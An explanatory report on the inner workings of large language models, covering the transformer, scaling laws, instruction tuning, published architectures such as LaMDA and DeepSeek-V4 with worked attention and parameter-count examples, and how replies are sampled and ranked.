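# How large language models work inside, and how much of it is known

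## What a large language model is, and why the design became dominant

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers make one by training a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers, on a very large collection of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do systems that write software or search the web for a user. "Large" has no fixed threshold, and the models in the history below have from about a hundred million to several hundred billion adjustable numbers.

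### The basic vocabulary

When a model is given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", a routine called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, the units the model reads and writes. A common word such as "city" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "Eiffel" may be split into two or three. The model then replaces each token with a *vector*, a list of numbers. The vector for "city" might start 0.12, −0.83, 0.40 and continue for several thousand entries.

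The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes one vector per token and outputs a revised vector of the same length. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for the final "of" reflects little more than the word itself, but by the top it has to contain the information needed to predict "Paris".

A large language model uses two kinds of numbers, *parameters* and *activations*. Training sets the parameters, also called weights, which then stay the same for every text. The model computes activations while it processes a particular text. For example, the entries in the stored starting vector for "city" are parameters. The third entry in the vector for "city" after the tenth layer is an activation, and it would be different in a sentence about the City of London.

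After the last layer, the model performs *next-token prediction*, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, perhaps 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.01 for "Lyon". The *training loss* measures how badly the model did. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Paris", the loss is about 0.1, but it would have been 4.6 if the model had given "Paris" a probability of only 0.01. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average, makes all those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch. The method can use so much text because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

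*Pretraining* is this process run on a vast general collection of text, such as web pages and books. A model that has only been pretrained may well continue a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set chosen to shape the model's behaviour, such as several thousand conversations in which questions are followed by answers.

### From translation to next-token prediction

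Before 2017, the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one position at a time and keeps a running summary, so it cannot process the fiftieth word until it has processed the forty-ninth. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which instead connects positions through attention. In this operation, each position collects a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that the network computes from the text. Information can therefore pass between any two words in one step, regardless of the distance between them, and training can process all positions at once.

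"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer as a design for translation. The larger version trained for three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score of overlap with human translations. The design's fit with parallel hardware probably mattered more for later work than its translation score. Its drawback was that attention compares every position in the text with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length.

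In 2018, at OpenAI, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, took the half of the transformer that produces text from left to right and trained it purely as a next-token predictor. Their model, later known as GPT-1, had 12 layers. Training chose the parameters Θ to maximise

L(Θ) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ),

where uᵢ is the i-th token of the collection and k is how many earlier tokens the model can see. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the loss described above.

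Raw text is plentiful, but text that people have labelled for a particular task is scarce. So they pretrained a network on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on each of 12 language tasks, adding almost no new parameters. It achieved the best result on nine of them, ahead of systems designed specifically for those tasks. They also varied how many pretrained layers they kept for fine-tuning. Each additional layer improved the results, which suggests that every layer had learned something generally useful from predicting the next word in the books.

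### The scaling laws

GPT-1 did not show how far the approach would go. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and plotted the loss. When data and computing power were not the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

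L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever size one starts from. These are small returns. By the same formula, halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. But they were dependable, and the same form held for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for computing power (0.050). The shape of the network hardly mattered: a wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

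A developer could therefore estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it, which largely explains why this design attracted and kept funding. But the law forecasts only the average loss over all tokens, not which abilities a lower loss will bring, and Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

OpenAI tested the forecast almost at once with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its kind. The trend held with only slight deviation as computing power increased another hundredfold.

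More surprisingly, GPT-3 could perform tasks without the fine-tuning that GPT-1 had needed for each one. Brown and colleagues left its parameters alone and put a few worked examples into the text they gave it. In one test, the model had to supply the last word of a passage. A plain next-token predictor has no information that the answer must be exactly one word, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote the examples as fill-in-the-blank lines, such as a sentence about Alice visiting her friend, followed by a blank, an arrow, and the answer "Bob". GPT-3 got 86.4% right with several such examples, compared with 76.2% with none. A single example lowered its accuracy to 72.5%, and the same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. The ability to use examples in this way, which they called in-context learning, grew with model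 size on most of the tasks they tried.

### Corrections to the case for size

Increasing a model's size did less for other qualities. Google announced LaMDA, a transformer trained on dialogue, in a blog post in May 2021 and released the technical paper in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of the model from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. Larger versions gave more sensible and more specific replies, but scaling alone left them far behind people on safety and on whether known sources supported their claims. Fine-tuning on conversations that paid workers had rated improved every measure, though the model stayed below human level on those two.

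Two months later a group at DeepMind, Google's sister company, found that the large models of the day were also too big for the computing power spent on them. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computing power into size: with ten times the budget, a model about 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, so that a tenfold budget buys a bit more than three times as much of each. They reached this by three methods of estimation that roughly agreed. One of them fits the loss as

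L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with D the number of training tokens. The term E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data, and the best use of a budget balances them.

Part of the disagreement came from how the two groups scheduled their training runs. Training programs usually make smaller adjustments as a run nears its end, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models. A loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the same model would reach in a run planned to stop at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, which showed a slight bend in the trend.

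The direct test was a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on over four times as much data with the same computing budget. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The figures below are from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the ratio is calculated from them.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
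|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The LaMDA figure counts the tokens used in training; Google's full dataset was far larger, at 2.81 trillion tokens. By the new estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on around 4 trillion tokens. The evidence at full scale was thin, since Gopher and Chinchilla were the only two large runs that could be cleanly compared. Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only when ignoring the compute needed to run the model after training. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a small model on many more tokens per parameter.

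The remaining step was to make the models do what people asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following an instruction. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked answers that the model had produced, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The rate of made-up content fell from 41% to 21% on tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text.

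OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and let anyone try it for free. The company had made it by fine-tuning a successor to GPT-3 with the methods used for InstructGPT, adding conversations to the training data. None of the ingredients was new. The transformer was five years old, and the underlying model had finished training early that year.

### The position in late 2026

The transformer remains the standard design, though its internals have changed. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues use "LLM" for large transformer-based models, including those that process images, computer code and commands to other software. Qwen3.5, one of the model families examined in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), follows every three layers of "linear attention" with one layer of ordinary attention.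 Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length. It is a form of recurrence, which came back into use five years after GPT-3. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), recent frontier models that use linear attention still include some ordinary attention, or attention over a limited window.

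Some researchers want to change the design more radically. Those who work on state-space models such as Mamba would build the network mostly or entirely from recurrent layers. Diffusion researchers build models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Inception's diffusion model Mercury 3 reaches 1,000 tokens a second, although the company's chief executive, quoted by Hiner (2026) in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, compares it with OpenAI's and Anthropic's small models. Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026) object in *Next-Concept Modeling* that diffusion models still need many passes over the whole text. World-model researchers, of whom Yann LeCun is the best known, doubt that text is the right place to start and train networks to predict how a physical scene will change.

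### Three senses of knowing how a model works

People disagree about whether anyone knows how these models work, and some of the disagreement is about what the phrase means.

"How a large language model works" can refer to its design, which includes the number of layers, the formula for attention, and how the outputs of different parts are added together. People specified all of this before training began. Google and OpenAI published the designs of LaMDA and GPT-3, respectively. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design a trade secret, including even its parameter count, but the company knows what the design is.

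It can also mean the parameter values. Training set these values without anyone choosing them, but the developer has them all in a file and can read any of them exactly. With the design and the values, a computer can calculate the probabilities a model will give for any text. Outsiders can do the same if the developer has released the file.

It can also mean the procedure that those values carry out, such as the steps by which the network gets from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the procedure and can point to the lines. The people who train a language model specify a goal and a way of adjusting numbers towards it, and they get whatever procedure happens to lower the loss. Reading the file does not reveal that procedure, just as reading a list of every connection in a person's brain would not reveal what they believe about Paris.

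Brown and colleagues had GPT-3's design and all 175 billion of its parameters, and they could measure how accuracy rose with each example added to the prompt. They still left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it had met in training. Scaling laws can likewise forecast the loss of a model that nobody has built yet, but not how the model will reach that loss.

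Researchers therefore have to discover the procedure by observing the finished model and experimenting on it, and estimates of how much of it they have found so far differ widely. Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A published design limits what a model can compute but leaves open most of what it does compute. Outputs show what the model did with the particular texts people tried. Reading its activations can establish that some piece of information is present inside, but to find out whether the answer depends on that information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation and running the model again. Audits then measure how much of a model's behaviour such findings account for. Because a claim that looks secure on one kind of evidence can fail on another, this report takes each kind in turn, starting with designs, which are the least disputed.

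## What the published designs say a model is made of

A published design for a language model consists mostly of a few sizes and formulas. Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA in a few lines: 64 layers, a vector of 8,192 numbers for each token, feed-forward layers 65,536 wide, 128 attention heads of size 128 in each layer, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. These sizes and the usual transformer formulas are enough to follow a sentence through the model and count its parameters. In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) responded to claims that LaMDA was sentient. They found that its architecture was similar to the GPT family's and had no advance over comparable models that could support such claims.

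### From text to vectors

LaMDA's tokenizer uses byte pair encoding. A program builds the vocabulary in advance, starting from single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds the merged pair as a new symbol. Then it repeats the search with the new symbol included. In English, "t" and "h" would merge early and "th" and "e" soon after, so "the" becomes a single token. If "Eiffel" stays in three pieces and every other word is one token, "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" is ten tokens long.

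The model has a table with one row of 8,192 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and it copies the row for each token in the text. This step, the *embedding*, ignores context, so "bank" gets the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately.

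### Attention, worked by hand

An attention head multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices of parameters, which gives three shorter vectors: a *query* q = xW_Q, a *key* k = xW_K and a *value* v = xW_V. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first token receives from the second. What it receives is the second token's value. For the token at position i,

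output_i = Σⱼ w_ij vⱼ, with w_ij = exp(q_i·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q_i·kₘ / √d),

where j and m run over the positions up to and including i. The product q·k means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The number d is the length of the query, 128 in LaMDA, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The exponentials and the division, an operation known as *softmax*, turn any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

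Suppose the text is "Anna hurt herself", with one token per word, and a head with d = 2 has produced these vectors:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| herself | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The query of "herself" gives 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 with the key of "Anna", 1 with that of "hurt" and 2 with its own. Dividing by √2 makes these 2.83, 0.71 and 1.41. Their exponentials are 16.92, 2.03 and 4.11, which add up to 23.06, so the weights are 0.734, 0.088 and 0.178. The output is

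0.734 × (3, 0) + 0.088 × (0, 2) + 0.178 × (1, 1) = (2.38, 0.35).

Most of what "herself" receives has come from "Anna".

The word "hurt" can receive values only from "Anna" and itself. Its scores are 0 and 1, its weights are 0.33 and 0.67, and its output is (0.99, 1.34). "Anna" comes first, so it receives only its own value, (3, 0). The rule that no position can use anything that comes after it is called the *causal mask*. Training depends on this rule because it lets the program make a prediction at every position of a text in a single pass, without any position having access to the answer.

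LaMDA does this 128 times in each layer, once per head, and each head has its own three matrices. The 128 outputs, joined end to end, make 16,384 numbers, which a fourth matrix converts back into a vector of 8,192 numbers. LaMDA has 64 layers, so it has 8,192 heads in total.

The formula ignores word order. If "Anna" and "hurt" are swapped, "herself" still receives (2.38, 0.35), because a sum is the same in any order. LaMDA adds information about order with a method from T5, an earlier Google model. Each head has a learned number for each range of distances between words, and adds it to the score before taking the exponential. A head with strongly negative numbers for long distances will draw almost entirely on nearby words.

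### The feed-forward layer

After attention, each token's vector passes through the feed-forward layer on its own. LaMDA uses a gated version:

FF(x) = (GELU(xW₁) ⊙ xW₂) W₃.

The matrices W₁ and W₂ each turn the 8,192 numbers into 65,536, ⊙ multiplies the two results entry by entry, and W₃ turns the product back into 8,192 numbers. GELU is a fixed curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Without a nonlinear step of this kind, the layer's matrix multiplications could be replaced by a single one.

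Each of the 65,536 entries in the middle is a *neuron*. Suppose that for some token the W₁ side of a neuron comes to 3 and the W₂ side to 2. GELU(3) is 2.996, so the neuron's activation is 5.99, and the layer adds 5.99 times that neuron's row of W₃ to its output. If the W₁ side were −3 instead, the activation would be −0.008 and the neuron would contribute almost nothing, so the W₁ side acts as a gate. LaMDA has about 4.2 million neurons across all its layers.

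### The residual stream and the final scores

Neither part of a layer replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it:

x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + FF(x).

(The formulas leave out a normalisation step, which rescales vectors to a standard size.) The running vector is called the *residual stream*. After LaMDA's last layer, it is the sum of the original embedding and 128 additions, two from each layer. A head in layer 40 can therefore use something that layer 3 added, even if the layers between didn't use it. Researchers can also split the final vector into these parts to see how much each component contributed.

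To make its prediction, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is 32,000 raw scores, or *logits*, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Paris" gets a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.01, their logits are 4.5 apart, because "Paris" is 90 times as likely and e^4.5 is about 90.

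### Counting LaMDA's parameters

Four matrices per layer belong to attention, each connecting 8,192 numbers with 16,384, and three belong to the feed-forward layer.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 8,192 × 16,384 | 536,870,912 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 8,192 × 65,536 | 1,610,612,736 |
| One layer | sum of the two | 2,147,483,648 |
| All layers | 64 × 2,147,483,648 | 137,438,953,472 |

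Google reports 137 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, which would add only about 0.26 billion. The agreement supports the description, because ungated feed-forward layers, which have two matrices instead of three, would have given a total of 103 billion.

Exactly three quarters of the parameters are in the feed-forward layers, although popular explanations spend most of their space on attention. The widths also affect the parameter count more than the number of layers does. Shardlow and Przybyła compare LaMDA with the larger version of BERT, a 2018 Google transformer with 24 layers and 336 million parameters. LaMDA has less than three times as many layers but about 400 times as many parameters, because its layers are wider and the size of a matrix is the product of its two widths.

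These parameters got their values from pretraining on text drawn from Google's collection of 2.81 trillion tokens, or 1.56 trillion words. Thoppilan and colleagues counted 2.97 billion documents and 1.12 billion dialogues in it, with over 90% of the material in English. The collection was nearly 40 times larger than the one used to train Meena, Google's previous dialogue model. It included ordinary web pages as well as conversations so that LaMDA could serve as a general language model before its fine-tuning for dialogue. Pretraining took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU-v3 chips.

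### Layers that run only in part

LaMDA uses all 137 billion parameters for every token. The large open models of 2025 and 2026 mostly work differently. In a *mixture-of-experts* layer, many small feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of one big one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every expert, runs the experts with the highest scores, and adds their outputs together:

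y = E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where gᵢ is a weight based on expert i's score. Many designs also have a shared expert, which runs for every token.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives enough detail to repeat the LaMDA calculation. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer has one shared expert and 384 others, and the router picks six of the 384 for each token. An expert is a gated feed-forward network 3,072 wide, so it has 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 parameters, or 66 million. All the experts together have 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. The seven experts per layer that run for any one token have 28 billion parameters across all the layers, and attention and the remaining parts bring the total in use to 49 billion. The model therefore has the storage capacity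 of a very large model but needs only the computation of a much smaller one, though the hardware still has to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters.

According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese-language survey, the most common design now uses many small experts, sends each token to the few that score highest for it, and has some mechanism for spreading the load across experts. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, runs 8 of its 384 experts for each token, using 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters. Its successor runs 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. K3 was the first open model of that size, according to the developer's announcement, Kimi (2026).

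In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed function of the token's identity chooses the experts, so a given token goes to the same six in every text. In all the other layers, the choice depends on what the router learned in training. The design does not assign experts to subjects such as chemistry or French, although the word "expert" suggests it does.

### The memory that long texts need

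When a model writes, the query of each new token has to meet the keys of all the tokens before it. Those earlier keys and values never change, because of the causal mask, so the program stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of calculating them again. For LaMDA, one token needs

2 × 128 heads × 128 numbers × 64 layers = 2,097,152 numbers,

or about 4.2 megabytes at two bytes per number. At that rate, a text of 65,536 tokens, the length of a short novel, takes as much memory as the model's own parameters. A million tokens would take 4.2 terabytes, for a single conversation.

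Models now routinely accept a million tokens, so developers had to shrink the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later DeepSeek model, describes three ways to do this, and their effects multiply.

Developers can make each cache entry smaller by having attention heads share it. In *grouped-query attention*, each head has its own queries, but several heads use the same keys and values. If LaMDA's 128 heads shared eight sets of keys and values, its cache would shrink sixteenfold, to about 262 kilobytes per token. *Latent attention* stores one short vector for each token, from which every head derives its keys and values.

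Merging neighbouring tokens reduces the number of entries in the cache. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between layers that keep one entry for every 4 tokens and layers that keep one for every 128. With a million tokens, a 4-token layer has 250,000 entries, and in V4-Pro a small scoring network selects 1,024 of them for each query. A 128-token layer has only about 7,800, and each query uses them all. Both kinds of layer also have access to the latest 128 tokens unmerged. DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, the resulting cache is about 2% of the size a common grouped-query design with eight sets would need.

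Some layers can also reuse an earlier layer's entries instead of storing their own. V4.1-Flash does this, and it stores its main entries as four-bit numbers. Its cache grows by 890 bytes per token, about the size of 150 words of plain text. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token and LaMDA, on the figures above, roughly 4,700 times as much. The 890 bytes exclude the window of recent tokens, which stays the same size however long the text gets.

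The amount of computation has fallen too. V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more computation to write each token with a million tokens of context than with 4,000. It also runs most of the user's text through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, so it uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes.

### Hybrid attention and word order

Other developers use full attention in only some layers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that alternates one layer of full attention with three layers of *sliding-window attention*, where each token receives information only from a fixed number of recent tokens. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has three layers of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, for each layer of full attention. It handles a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of a design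 that uses full attention in every layer, as expected when only one layer in four has a growing cache. Kimi K3 has 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of full attention. With Qwen3.5, that makes four model families with about three layers of sliding-window or linear attention for each layer of full attention.

Many models now represent word order with *rotary positions*, which turn each query and key through an angle proportional to its place in the text. The query (2, 1) of "herself" and the key (2, 0) of "Anna" had a product of 4. If the angle grows by 30 degrees per position, the query of "herself", which comes two places later, turns 60 degrees further than the key, and the product falls to 0.27. It would also be 0.27 at positions 1,000 and 1,002, because only the distance counts. Real models use a different angle for each pair of dimensions, some so small that a query and key can still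 match across thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 of the 512 numbers in each query and key. Solar Open 2 has no position encoding. Its linear layers process the text in order, so their running summaries already depend on the order.

Even the residual stream is no longer always a plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four streams per token, X, and updates them by

X ← BX + C·F(AX),

where F is the attention or feed-forward part, A blends the four streams into one input, C distributes the output among them, and B mixes the streams with each other. Earlier versions of this idea often became numerically unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek requires the entries of B to be non-negative and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1, so that the mixing can never amplify the signal. The model calculates A, B and C afresh for every token. A researcher who wants to split the final vector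 into contributions from each layer therefore has more to keep track of than in LaMDA.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Share used | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 137 billion | 100% | Full in every layer |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6% | Three linear layers per full layer |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 4% | Three windowed layers per full layer |
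| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion when writing | 3% | Compressed, with entries shared between layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% | Compressed, at two strengths |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% | 69 linear layers, 24 full |

The V4.1-Flash total leaves out another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables. The model uses the last two, three or four tokens as an address and fetches the vector stored there. DeepSeek wanted to separate memorising from computing. The location of this memory is therefore public, unlike that of LaMDA's, but the design doesn't show what training put into it.

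### What closed developers no longer disclose

DeepSeek and Kimi released the weights of their models, so anyone can check the number and shape of the matrices. The training data is harder to check. DeepSeek reports 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and describes them by broad type.

Developers that keep their weights private now publish much less than Google did in 2022. The section on the model's data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a few general paragraphs long. It gives no parameter count, number of layers or architecture, so a reader cannot tell whether the model uses experts or how its attention works.

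European law requires a summary of the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as a ticked box, "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges. The ranges are wide, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The summary lists sources in similarly broad categories: web pages, reference works, source code, material from partners, and text generated by OpenAI's own earlier models. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

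OpenAI was one of six companies that scored zero in 2025 for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The others were Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Google had published such details in its earlier LaMDA paper. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though some of that drop may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and assessed several companies for the first time.

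### What a design leaves open

A model's design sets some limits that hold whatever the training data was. In LaMDA, no token can draw on a later one, and the model computes every prediction in 64 layers, however hard the question. In DeepSeek-V4, a query that looks back beyond the latest 128 tokens can reach earlier tokens only through merged entries, so it cannot pick out a single word there.

A model's design limits what the model can do, but is a poor guide to what it does within those limits. V4.1-Flash has a sliding window in each of its 40 layers, and each layer can extend the model's reach one window further back, so the design allows information to travel 40 windows. To rebuild a discarded window cache exactly, the program would have to process all 40 windows of text again. DeepSeek's engineers tried processing only the latest window, and the model did almost as well. So the trained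 model seems to make little use of the longer reach the design allows.

Designers do not always know why their own choices work. While training V4, DeepSeek ran into sudden jumps in the loss, which it traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters helped, and so did capping the extreme values. DeepSeek adopted both methods but wrote that it had no full theoretical explanation for either.

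Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The "Anna hurt herself" example shows the difference. The attention formula permits a head that connects "herself" with the person it refers to, but also one that always copies the previous word, or one that does nothing useful. The values in a head's matrices determine which of these it becomes. LaMDA already had its 8,192 heads, 64 layers and 137 billion parameters before training began, when the parameters were random and the output was noise.

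## How a model composes a reply

One run of a language model gives the probabilities for a single next token. To get a whole reply, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks the token that marks the end of a reply, or when it reaches a length limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the loop as

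f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where x is the prompt, f gives the next token for any text, and the dot means appending. A reply of 50 tokens takes 50 runs. Nothing carries over from one run to the next except the text and the cached keys and values, which the program could calculate again from the text. A model can still prepare for words it has not reached, as a later section shows with rhymes.

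### Drawing a token

The model's output is a list of logits, and the program has to turn them into a choice. It usually divides them first by a number T, the *temperature*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose someone has asked a chatbot why it likes the ocean, the reply so far is "I love the", and only five tokens are possible.

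| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waves | 4 | 0.865 | 0.636 | 0.429 | 0.665 |
| smell | 3 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| beach | 2 | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.158 | 0.090 |
| silence | 1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0 |
| invoice | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it out. The last column shows *top-k sampling* with k = 3. The program keeps only the three most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.665 gives "waves", anything from there to 0.910 gives "smell", and anything higher gives "beach". If the number is 0.70, the reply continues "I love the smell", and the next run starts from that text.

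Discarding unlikely tokens matters because a reply involves many draws. If unsuitable tokens had a combined probability of only 2% at each step, a reply of 50 tokens would have a 64% chance of containing at least one. Using a fixed k is a crude remedy because the number of reasonable tokens can vary from two to two hundred. Shardlow and Przybyła describe a more recent method, *nucleus sampling*, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep three tokens at T = 1 and four at T = 2.

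The only random step is drawing each token. The network's run is deterministic, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of what these networks can compute. A program can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called *greedy search*. *Beam search* is also deterministic but looks further ahead. It keeps a fixed number of partial replies, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and retains the highest-scoring results (*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, 2020).

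The most probable replies tend to be dull. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper on Meena, compares ten replies from beam search, which looks for highly probable replies, with ten from sampling. The question was "Why do you like the ocean?" The beam-search replies were all variations on two sentences, such as "I don't like the ocean, I love it." The sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, a degree in marine biology and a childhood in the desert. The model gave all the sampled replies a much lower probability per token than the least probable beam-search reply.

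### LaMDA's sixteen candidates

A single randomly sampled reply can be poor, so LaMDA generated 16 complete replies for each turn and chose one. It drew every token from the 40 most probable, with no temperature adjustment. Thoppilan and colleagues took this method, *sample-and-rank*, from Meena, which used 20 candidates and a temperature of 0.88.

The version of LaMDA that had only been pretrained ranked its candidates by likelihood and length. Likelihood alone would favour short replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and shrinks with each one added. Meena's score was the log of this probability divided by the number of tokens. If each token has probability 0.2 in a three-token reply and 0.4 in a ten-token reply, the short reply is more probable as a whole (0.008 against 0.0001), but the long one scores higher (−0.92 against −1.61).

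A score like this measures how typical a reply is of the training text. It reflects good sense or safety only as far as typical replies have them, so the fine-tuned LaMDA ranked its candidate replies by its own ratings instead.

### One model that writes and rates

LaMDA can only predict tokens, so Google presented both jobs, writing replies and rating them, as text to be continued. One training string was "What's up? RESPONSE not much." The training program calculated the loss only on the words after RESPONSE, so the model learned to write replies. Other strings added a rating, such as "What's up? RESPONSE not much. SENSIBLE 1" or the same exchange followed by "INTERESTING 0" or "UNSAFE 0". For these, the program calculated the loss only on the final digit, so the model learned to predict the rating.

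To rate a candidate, the program appends the word SENSIBLE and reads off the probability that the next token is "1", called P(sensible). This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, so only a few more tokens need to go through it. P(sensible) is a prediction of the label a paid worker would have given, made without inspecting how the model produced the reply.

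The program first drops every candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sends the winner. "Specific" means that the reply fits this conversation and not just any conversation. If someone writes that they love Eurovision, "Me too" is sensible but not specific.

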